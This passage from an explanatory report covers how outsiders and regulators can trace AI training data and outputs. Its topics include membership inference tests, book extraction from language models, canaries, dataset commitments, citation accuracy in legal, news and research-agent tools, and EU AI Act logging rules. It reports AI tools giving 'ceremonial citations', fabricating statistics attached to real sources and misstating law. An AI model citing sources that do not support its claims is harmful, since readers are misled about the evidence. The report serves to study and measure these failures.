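The score also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard copyright notice scores well even if the developer didn't train on that copy, and a strange poem scores badly even if it was in the training data. One correction compares the score with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Another uses only the least expected tokens. The best correction takes the difference between the model's score and that of a reference model, built similarly but without the document.

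The tester then picks a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. Suppose a developer trained a model on 1,000 of 10,000 books, and a test flags 10% of those books and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Used | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 8,910 | 9,810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, 90 of the 190 flags are wrong. If the test flags an author's book and she accuses the developer of using it, her chance of being right is only slightly better than even. If the test doesn't flag her book, she learns almost nothing, because the chance that the developer used it falls only from 10% to about 9%.

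The share of correct flags also depends on how many of the books the developer used:

share correct = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Here p is the share of books used, TPR is the share of used books that the test correctly flags, and FPR is the share of unused books that it wrongly flags. If the developer had used only 100 of the 10,000 books, the same test would produce 10 true flags and 99 false ones. An outsider usually doesn't know p, so they can't work out how likely a flag is to be correct, even if they know TPR and FPR.

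### What current tests achieve

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the chance that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Early tests on large language models did badly, possibly because good reference models took too much compute to train. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Even with 128 reference models for each test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model was trained on a suitably large dataset in a single pass, as is common in practice, and it was 0.55 for the largest model. Training with ten passes instead of one raised the AUC for one smaller model from 0.57 to 0.80.

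Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, had an almost ideal reference model for their tests. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose training data and methods the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published. They repeated a late stage of its training with the same data in the same order, but inserted 7,814 documents. They picked each one at random from a pair of documents of similar type, length and difficulty. Ai2's own model served as the reference, since it was trained on the same data without the insertions.

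For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.77. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 3.8% of them. In the example of the 10,000 books, it would flag 38 books correctly and 90 wrongly. Tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6%, compared with 1% for random flagging.

Several things made detection easier:

- **Adjusting for noise:** dividing each document's score by its estimated random error raised the share caught from 3.8% to 8.8%.
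- **Separate thresholds:** also setting a threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%, though only to 12.5% for scientific papers. This takes comparison documents of the same kind that the developer didn't use.
- **Repetition:** for scientific papers, the basic test caught 6% after one copy, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These figures are rough, because the groups with several copies had only about 100 pairs each.

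A bestseller with copies all over the web should be much easier to detect than an obscure novel. Further training to turn the model into a chatbot left 89% of the documents' average effect, so the later training of a commercial product may not remove the evidence of what the model was trained on. But documents used early in a training stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of that stage.

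Banaei and colleagues studied one small model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 published tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Two tests tied for the best AUC, 0.68, and one of them was the simple comparison with a compression program. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so there is little reason to expect larger models alone to solve the problem.

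Results are much better for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3% of the documents used to fine-tune GPT-2, an old and small model, at the same 1% false-positive rate. In the book example, that would mean correctly flagging 663 books and wrongly flagging 90. A bank that suspects a vendor of fine-tuning a model on its customer letters may therefore have a better chance of finding out than a novelist whose book was a small part of a training set of trillions of tokens.

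### Why a flag isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that these tests can't establish that a developer trained a model on an arbitrary document. To convince a judge, the novelist would have to show that the test rarely flags her book when the developer hasn't used it. She would need to know how the same model would have behaved without the book. But she doesn't know what else was in the training data, and even if she did, she couldn't afford to train a new model.

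Many researchers have estimated the false-positive rate from documents that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training. But newer articles also differ in topic and style. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem using a well-known membership test, which had distinguished Wikipedia articles from before and after a cut-off date with an AUC of about 0.7. They replaced the older articles with ones that the developers had kept out of training. If the test detected membership, its AUC should have fallen to 0.5, the same as guessing. It stayed at 0.7 because the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

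An author could instead compare her published book with drafts she never released. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the training data. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews, news and fan fiction about him.

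I think it matters who is doing the testing.

Banaei and colleagues could measure a false-positive rate because OLMo's data and training methods are public. A reference model that Ai2 had trained on the same data in another order had 92% of the exact twin's advantage over guessing. A developer could build such a reference for its own model, so the lack of a false-positive rate is mostly a problem of access. Better access wouldn't make the evidence about a single document much stronger, though, because even the ideal reference missed most documents.

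### From one document to a collection

An author usually has more than one page to test. Maini and colleagues propose dataset inference, which asks whether a developer used a whole collection:

1. The author supplies published passages that she suspects the developer used, and comparable passages that she never published.
2. An arbiter with access to the model's probabilities runs many membership tests on half of each set, and fits a simple model that learns which tests separate the two.
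3. The arbiter applies that combination to the other halves and checks statistically whether the suspect passages score differently from the unpublished ones.

Researchers tested a method for detecting training data on the Pythia models, whose developers published both the training data and the held-out text. With 1,000 passages, the method distinguished training text from held-out text in every part of the dataset, with *p*-values below 0.1. When it compared two sets of held-out text, the *p*-values were always above 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, because it allows a false alarm in one case in ten even if all the assumptions hold.

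Collections are easier to detect than single documents because faint signals add up while random noise averages out. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs of documents were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used in a training stage, at a 5% false-positive rate. With a weaker reference, the public version of the model from just before that stage, it took 87 pairs.

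But a mismatch between the two sets doesn't cancel out across many documents. Training a model on thousands of scientific papers also made unseen papers easier for it to predict, and this effect was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A novelist's unpublished drafts might mislead the test in the same way if an editor had polished everything she published.

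Most versions of the method also need the model's probabilities, which a chatbot doesn't show its users. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids this by fine-tuning the model on part of the collection and measuring how much its outputs change. This works only if the vendor lets customers fine-tune the model. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also needs only the output text, but its method can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection.

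### Getting the text back out

The most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a text is that it can reproduce the text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is demanding because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would still produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

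They also ran the procedure on novels published after the models were trained. In the novel they report in most detail, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for a successful extraction.

Most of the models had memorized little of most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and the Harry Potter book's opening words were enough to generate a nearly perfect copy of it. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was in a dataset that Meta had used, yet less than 0.4% of it could be extracted from the same model at a threshold of 1%. Failing to extract a book is therefore no evidence that a developer didn't use it.

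Language models in commercial products can also reproduce books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages from them, and in a few cases nearly whole books.

Extraction and membership tests tend to find different documents. Hayes and colleagues ran a membership test on a pool of texts, half of which were training data. Of the 1,000 texts the test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

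Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as proof that a model was trained on a passage if the passage is long and hard to guess. But extraction doesn't prove where the developer got the text. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, a model whose training data didn't include whole copyrighted books, could complete Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech that one of the test books quotes. It had probably learned them from other sources. To show that a developer downloaded a pirated copy rather than bought one, a publisher needs the developer's provenance records.

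### Completing a text that wasn't there

Reproducing a short passage is weaker evidence that a model was trained on it than reproducing a whole book. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could finish after seeing the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the training data, trained new models and tested whether the new models could still finish them.

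When researchers deleted only exact copies of the target sequences from the training data, the retrained models still completed up to 40% of them. Near-copies explained much of this, since a search for exact matches misses a quotation with one different comma. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, the models still completed about 1%. Those were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, notes that many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

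Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They took texts too recent to be in the models' training data, such as part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. They replaced tokens at random in some copies and switched letters between upper and lower case in others. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original, but after brief fine-tuning on the copies, several models could reproduce the original word for word.

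A developer could truthfully say that a search of its dataset didn't find an article, even if its model reproduces that article on request. An author who gets a model to complete one of her sentences has shown that the model learned the sentence somewhere, but not necessarily from her book.

### Which data shaped an output

Whether the novel contributed to a particular story depends on what the model would have written without it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the novel. A vendor could retrain a small credit model in an afternoon, but retraining a large language model for every disputed document would be prohibitively expensive.

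Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If f(x) is the model's output for case x, then leaving out training example z changes it by approximately

(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

n is the number of training examples. ∇L(z) describes how the error on z changes as each parameter changes, and so which way z pulls the model. H describes how sharply the average error over all the training data curves, and so how firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place. ∇f(x) describes how the output responds to each parameter.

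Suppose a crude credit model gives everyone the average score of 100 past applicants, which is 650. One of those applicants had a score of 800. If the loss is half the squared error, H and ∇f(x) are both 1, and ∇L(z) is 650 − 800 = −150. The formula predicts that leaving out this applicant would lower everyone's score by 1.50 points. Recalculating the average without the applicant lowers it by 1.52.

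The formula is harder to use on large models. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error, which is often untrue of large neural networks. It further assumes that leaving out the example moves the parameters only a little, which may not hold when researchers remove a big group of documents.

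The estimates are also hard to check. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an attribution method that needs less computation, describes a benchmark based on facts that a language model gets right only after fine-tuning on a set of short texts. An attribution method scores well if it finds the texts that state the fact. But the model may have learned the fact from other texts, so a good score doesn't prove a causal link. Confirming the link would again require retraining the model without the texts the method found.

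Many outputs don't come from any single training document. If a vendor trained a credit model on two million loan files, removing any one of them would usually change an applicant's score by far less than a point. Measuring the effect of a group of files, such as everything from one credit bureau, would be more useful, and the vendor could do that by retraining the model without that group.

### Why a textual match isn't a cause

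Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace at Ai2 to trace a model's answers to its training data by matching words. Influence functions, according to their paper *OLMoTrace*, take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens. The tool searches the entire training data of several OLMo models, which for the largest is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest runs of words in an answer that also appear in the data, keeps the rarer ones and shows up to ten documents for each. The search is fast because it uses an index that sorts the data alphabetically from every starting position. An answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average, on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state storage.

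The search finds exact matches, but a match does not show that a document influenced the model's output. In one example, OLMoTrace found documents containing the same words as a model's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The model could have learned the fact from any of those documents, or from pages that worded it differently, and it might well have given the same answer if none of the displayed documents had been in the data. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the matches as causes or citations. Its accuracy figures measure how relevant the documents are, with GPT-4o rating the first one shown 1.82 on average on a scale from 0 to 3.

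Training text can also influence a model's output without matching it exactly. In the deletion experiment, models learned sentences from near-copies that an exact search would have missed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness in OLMoTrace when it traces computer code. Renaming the variables breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share, so OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for snippets of more than 15 tokens.

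OLMoTrace is useful for finding out whether a striking phrase is original, or for checking a claim against a training document that states it. It searches after the model has answered, unlike products that fetch documents first and cite them. It needs the full training data, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers publish all of that data or offer such a search.

### Markers planted before training

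A data owner who plans ahead can get much better evidence. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, which are random strings that an owner hides in a document before publishing it. A newspaper might generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random, hide it in the code of its web pages and keep the other 999 secret. Later it would test how well a model predicts each of the 1,000 strings.

If the developer didn't use the pages, the published string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance that it ranks among the first k of N strings is at most

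k / N.

A place in the top ten would therefore have a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The newspaper doesn't need a reference model or any knowledge of the other training data, because it created the comparison strings itself.

This works only if the draw happens before training and nothing else depends on it. A newspaper that picked its comparison strings afterwards could choose ones the model predicts badly. It should therefore deposit the list and the result of the draw with someone independent. The string also has to be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

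A developer may strip out hidden code when it cleans the data, and a canary that appears only once may leave too faint a trace to detect, so a canary that ranks in the middle doesn't prove that the developer didn't use the data. Ranking canaries also generally requires the model's probabilities. But a publisher that puts a different canary in each customer's copy could learn which copy the developer obtained, which ordinary membership tests can't show.

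Watermarks spread the signal through the text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour the same words, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This might suit a company that publishes machine-written product descriptions, but a novelist would probably not want a random key to influence her choice of words.

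### Commitments to a dataset

Markers help owners catch a developer using their data, while a cryptographic commitment lets a developer make a claim about its dataset that others can check later. The commitment relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single character in a file produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

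The developer computes a fingerprint for every file, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint is left. It publishes that last fingerprint, with a date, before training starts. If a borrower later asks whether her loan file was among two million, the developer can prove that the file was included by producing it and about 21 intermediate fingerprints. Anyone can recompute the chain and check that it ends in the published value, without seeing the other files. If the developer has sorted the fingerprints, and an auditor has confirmed the order, it can also prove that a file is missing by showing the two adjacent fingerprints that the file's own would fall between.

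The timing matters here as well. A developer that made its commitment after receiving a complaint could simply leave out the disputed file.

Proof that a file is missing has the same weakness as an exact search, because a copy with one extra space has a different fingerprint. A commitment also doesn't show that the developer trained the model on those files and no others. Somebody would have to check the training itself. Banaei and colleagues did something close to this when they reconstructed the order of OLMo's training data and resumed training from a saved version of the model. An auditor could ask a developer to save such versions regularly, then rerun a few short stretches with the committed data and check whether the results agree. This would take far less computation than repeating the whole training, but the developer would have to keep the saved versions and the order of the data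 from the start.

### What outsiders, insiders and regulators can find out

| Question | Outsider who can only use the model | Insider with data and records | Regulator with access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this document in the data? | Sometimes, if the model recites a long passage | Yes, by searching for copies and near-copies | Yes, if it is in the files the developer handed over |
| Was this collection in the data? | Sometimes, with well-matched unused text | Yes, by searching | Yes, by searching, with statistical tests for files that may be missing |
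| Where did the developer get it? | Rarely, unless each copy carried its own marker | Yes, if someone kept the records | Only if it can also demand those records |
| Did it affect this output? | Hardly ever | Estimates, or retraining where affordable | The same, if it can order the developer to do the work |

The regulator's conclusions depend on whether it has received the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues distinguish checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder, because the inspector has to know what might be missing. A publisher that suspects a developer of using its archive could help by giving the regulator the archive and comparable unpublished articles. If it has the power, the regulator could then order the developer to supply the model's probabilities and a suitable reference model, which the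 publisher could not have obtained on its own.

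## Tests of source citations and logs in running systems

A trained model contains no record of where it learned a fact, so tracing an answer back to the training data is hard even for insiders. Many products offer a simpler kind of traceability through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the product searches for relevant documents, generates an answer from them and links to the sources.

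### How a cited answer can go wrong

Suppose the refused applicant asks her lender's chatbot how long a default stays on a credit file. A typical system works like this:

1. Software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares that list with similar lists for thousands of stored passages and picks the closest few.
3. It pastes those passages into a prompt, together with the question.
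4. A language model writes an answer based on the prompt.
5. The model or a separate program attaches links to the passages.

The model can then work from the text in the prompt, as a student can in an open-book exam. But any of these steps can fail and still leave a working link. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found this in *Hallucination-Free?* when they tested three legal research tools.

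The search may return the wrong document. In one exchange, a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The answer named a real case that another judge had decided. The plaintiff was William Luther, so the search had probably matched the names.

A model can also cite the right document but misinterpret it. An answer from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that a court had recognized players' rights to content they made in the game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced.

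Sometimes a claim seems to come from the model's training instead of the documents. The tool Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. All three articles cited in the answer discussed the reversal, and one mentioned it in its title. The model may have learned the old rule from decades of earlier text, but outsiders can't confirm this because the tool doesn't show which passages the model received.

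Attaching source links can also cause problems. Some Westlaw answers stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out cases marked as overruled. If so, the software omits the links a lawyer most needs to check.

Even a correct citation may not answer the applicant's question. If she asks the chatbot why the lender refused her, it might quote the lending policy accurately and link to the right page, but the credit model that scored her may never have used that policy.

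### Measuring citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures that researchers still use:

- **Citation recall:** the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

A made-up chatbot answer with four statements and five citations shows how they work.

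| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A default stays on file for six years | Credit bureau's guide | Yes |
| Anyone can ask the bureau to correct an error | Regulator's guide | Yes |
| (same statement) | Lender's list of fees | No |
| The bureau has to reply within 28 days | Regulator's rules | Yes |
| A refusal doesn't lower a credit score | Lender's home page | No |

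Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations support their statement, so precision is 60%.

Some sentences need more than one source. If one page gives the six years and another explains when they start, neither page alone fully supports a sentence that contains both facts. The two pages together do support it, so both citations count towards precision.

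A system can have high recall but low precision, or the reverse. Linking every statement to every page on the web would give high recall and very low precision. An answer with 20 statements and only one citation, which is correct, would have perfect precision but only 5% recall.

Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. The last statement in the table may be true even though the home page doesn't mention it, and the first may be false if the bureau's guide is out of date. The instructions for the AI judge in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore treat support from the cited source and the truth of the claim as separate questions. For example, if the applicant's credit file wrongly listed another woman's default, the statement "You have a default", with a link to the file, would score 100% on both measures.

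### What the tests found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat), using 1,450 queries for each, and had 34 people judge them. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The recall standard was strict, because even obvious statements needed a source. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96), possibly because engines that copied closely from web pages had accurate citations but often included irrelevant text.

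Those were early products for general use, whereas legal research tools search curated databases. Vendors advertised these tools as reliable, and LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues publicly registered 202 legal questions before testing the tools, so that they couldn't pick the ones that produced the worst answers. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

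| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and supported | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |

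Some answers went wrong for more than one reason, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Better searches would have helped LexisNexis more, while Westlaw mostly needed a model that interpreted its sources more accurately. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

Retrieval did help. GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time when it answered without documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The LexisNexis slogan was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so their rates don't apply to a lawyer's average query. They also appear to have tested older versions of the products, according to a later article from LLRX (2026).

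The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of news answers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 usable answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 common questions in May and June 2025. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had a serious problem with sources.

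*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) describes different kinds of citation problems. Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule to a German news programme, but the cited page didn't contain it. In answer to a question about the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages from a Belgian broadcaster but referred to only three. One of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

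Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to that broadcaster. The test may have encouraged this, since every question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's content where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The broadcasters also aren't neutral, because AI answers may be taking away their audience. Even so, their own comparison shows that the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's tests fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in this one.

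Readers could catch many of these errors by opening the links, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they do, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

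### Research agents and longer chains

The newest tests cover research agents, which run many searches on their own and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. An AI judge that they had calibrated against human review made the last two assessments.

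For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would therefore often trust a citation that doesn't support the claim.

The cited pages supported a smaller share of claims when the models could search more. With a limit of two tool calls, which are mostly searches, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. That share fell to 46% with a limit of ten and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. A longer report may still contain more supported claims in total, but the reader has to open the links to find out which claims are supported.

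Onweller and colleagues scored harshly in places. They applied a single citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and they counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Newer models have also come out since these tests. A vendor that advertises "95% citation accuracy" should have to say whether that means working links, relevant pages or supported claims.

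Research agents are also harder to debug because a claim may pass through several agents before it reaches the report. One searches, another writes notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems on 20 questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model and often attached invented statistics to real sources.

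Comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received showed where the errors began. In AI-Q, the note-writing agent made mistakes in 71% of the sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Yet 85% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator, so fixing the note-writing agent first because of its higher error rate would have left most of them in place. About 30% of the errors that started with the orchestrator were claims its inputs didn't support, and the rest were citation problems, such as leaving one out.

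Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, a gain only slightly larger than the standard error of either figure. Their AI judge matched human labels exactly on only 76% of 50 test sentences. They could find the faulty step only because the systems had recorded what passed between the agents, since someone with just the finished report could see that a citation failed but not why.

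### What a decision log has to contain

A decision log records the input, the processing steps and the output of one run of a system, so that someone can reconstruct the decision months later, when the data, the software and perhaps the staff have changed. In the loan example, several organizations may each hold part of this record.

| Entry | In the loan example | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
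| Input | The applicant's answers on the form | Lender |
| Data version | Her credit file as it stood when the lender fetched it | Lender, or only the credit bureau if the lender saved just a reference number |
| Model version | The exact release that calculated her score | Vendor |
| Retrieved material | Policy pages that an AI assistant showed the loan officer | Lender or the assistant's supplier |
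| Settings | The cut-off of 620, any prompts, and rules that change the output | Split between lender and vendor |
| Output and human action | Her score, who confirmed the refusal, and whether that person changed anything | Lender |

Whether such a log is useful depends on small choices about what to save. If the lender saves only a link to the credit file and the bureau later corrects the file, the link will lead to the corrected version and the evidence of the mistake will be gone. The lender also needs to save the original output, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A model's version number is of little help once the vendor has deleted that version.

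Many companies log much less than this. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article for privacy professionals, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot write that companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or later processing. Such a log holds roughly what Ashby's engineer could record when he could see only the terminals of the box. Jankov and Piernot don't give figures on how common this is, but their explanation is convincing. Different organizations control the chain of models, data sources and business rules that produces a decision, and the one that has to explain the decision often doesn't hold the evidence.

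A lender may buy applicants' scores from a vendor that runs the model on its own servers. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in May, the vendor replaces the model in June without the lender noticing, and the applicant complains in September. The lender's staff can look up her score and their cut-off, but they can't rerun the old model. The vendor may still have that model, but it has no record of what the loan officer did, and it may see little reason to help someone who isn't its customer.

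Another weakness of a log is that the company keeping it may have something to hide. The fingerprints that let a developer commit to a dataset can also help here. If the lender deposited a fingerprint of each day's log with an independent body, this would expose any later change to the log, but not entries that were false from the start.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, in the text published in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to a system, follow how it performs after sale and monitor it in use. The Act classifies credit scoring of people as high-risk, so the rule covers the lender's model.

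Article 12 is much less specific than the table above. It lists minimum entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the article doesn't expressly mention the model version or the cut-off. A lender could argue that a log with fairly little detail complies, and a regulator could reply that such a log doesn't provide the traceability the article requires.

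The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as amended that year. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

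The delay was partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. So vendors that are building logging into their products have to guess what the final standards will require.

Under other articles, vendors and deployers must each keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months, while financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The limit to logs under their control matters because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions from the deployer, but Article 12 doesn't entitle the deployer to a copy of everything on the vendor's servers.

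Ideally, a lender would settle this in the contract before buying. It could require the vendor to send the model version with every score, give notice of updates, keep old versions working for as long as applicants can complain, and answer questions about a disputed case by a fixed deadline. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get all of this from a large vendor, which is a good reason to put the list of entries into a standard.

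### What the log settles for the applicant

Suppose the lender has a complete log and shows the applicant the relevant part. It contains the credit file exactly as the bureau sent it on the day of the decision, including a £2,300 default on a car loan. She has never had a car loan, and the entry lists her name with a different date of birth.

This proves that the lender used a wrong record. She doesn't need to understand the model to show this, and the lender can't refute it by saying that its current copy of the file looks correct. The log also shows which bureau supplied the entry, and that bureau can check whether it sent the same entry to other lenders.

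The log alone doesn't prove that the default caused the refusal, since it lists every input, not just those that mattered. With the simple points system from earlier, anyone could check by adding back the points she lost for the default. With a more complex model, somebody has to rerun the logged version without the default. If the new score is 655, she would have received the loan.

Now suppose the default is hers after all, but it is a £40 phone bill left unpaid five years ago. Every entry in the log is correct. Running the model again shows that the bill lowered her score by 60 points, as much as a missed mortgage payment would have. She reasonably wants to know why, but the reason isn't in the log. It depends on what the model learned from two million old loan files, and perhaps on someone's decision to give every default the same label, whatever its size. To investigate that, someone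 would have to examine the training data and how the vendor prepared them.

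## Audits of datasets and their records

Few outsiders can examine a vendor's loan files, but researchers have audited several freely downloadable datasets used to train well-known models. These audits are the best evidence of what provenance work can deliver, because auditors can read the files directly instead of inferring their contents from a model's behaviour.

### A datasheet written too late

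BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT downloaded from the ebook site Smashwords. The researchers documented it with a short paragraph and six statistics. Google used it to train the language model BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote the missing datasheet years later, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. The dataset's creators had stopped distributing the files by then, so Bandy and Vincent got them through a security hole in the creators' website. They compared the files with a newer copy of the dataset and with the listings of 411,826 books on Smashwords.

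The creators had reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were distinct. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. As the membership experiments showed, extra copies of a text leave a stronger trace in a model. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the Smashwords catalogue.

The writers whose books are in BookCorpus had put them online for free, but nobody had asked them whether the books could be used to train software. A sentence forbidding redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appears 111 times in the dataset. Bandy and Vincent found listings for 2,680 of the books, 406 of which were no longer free.

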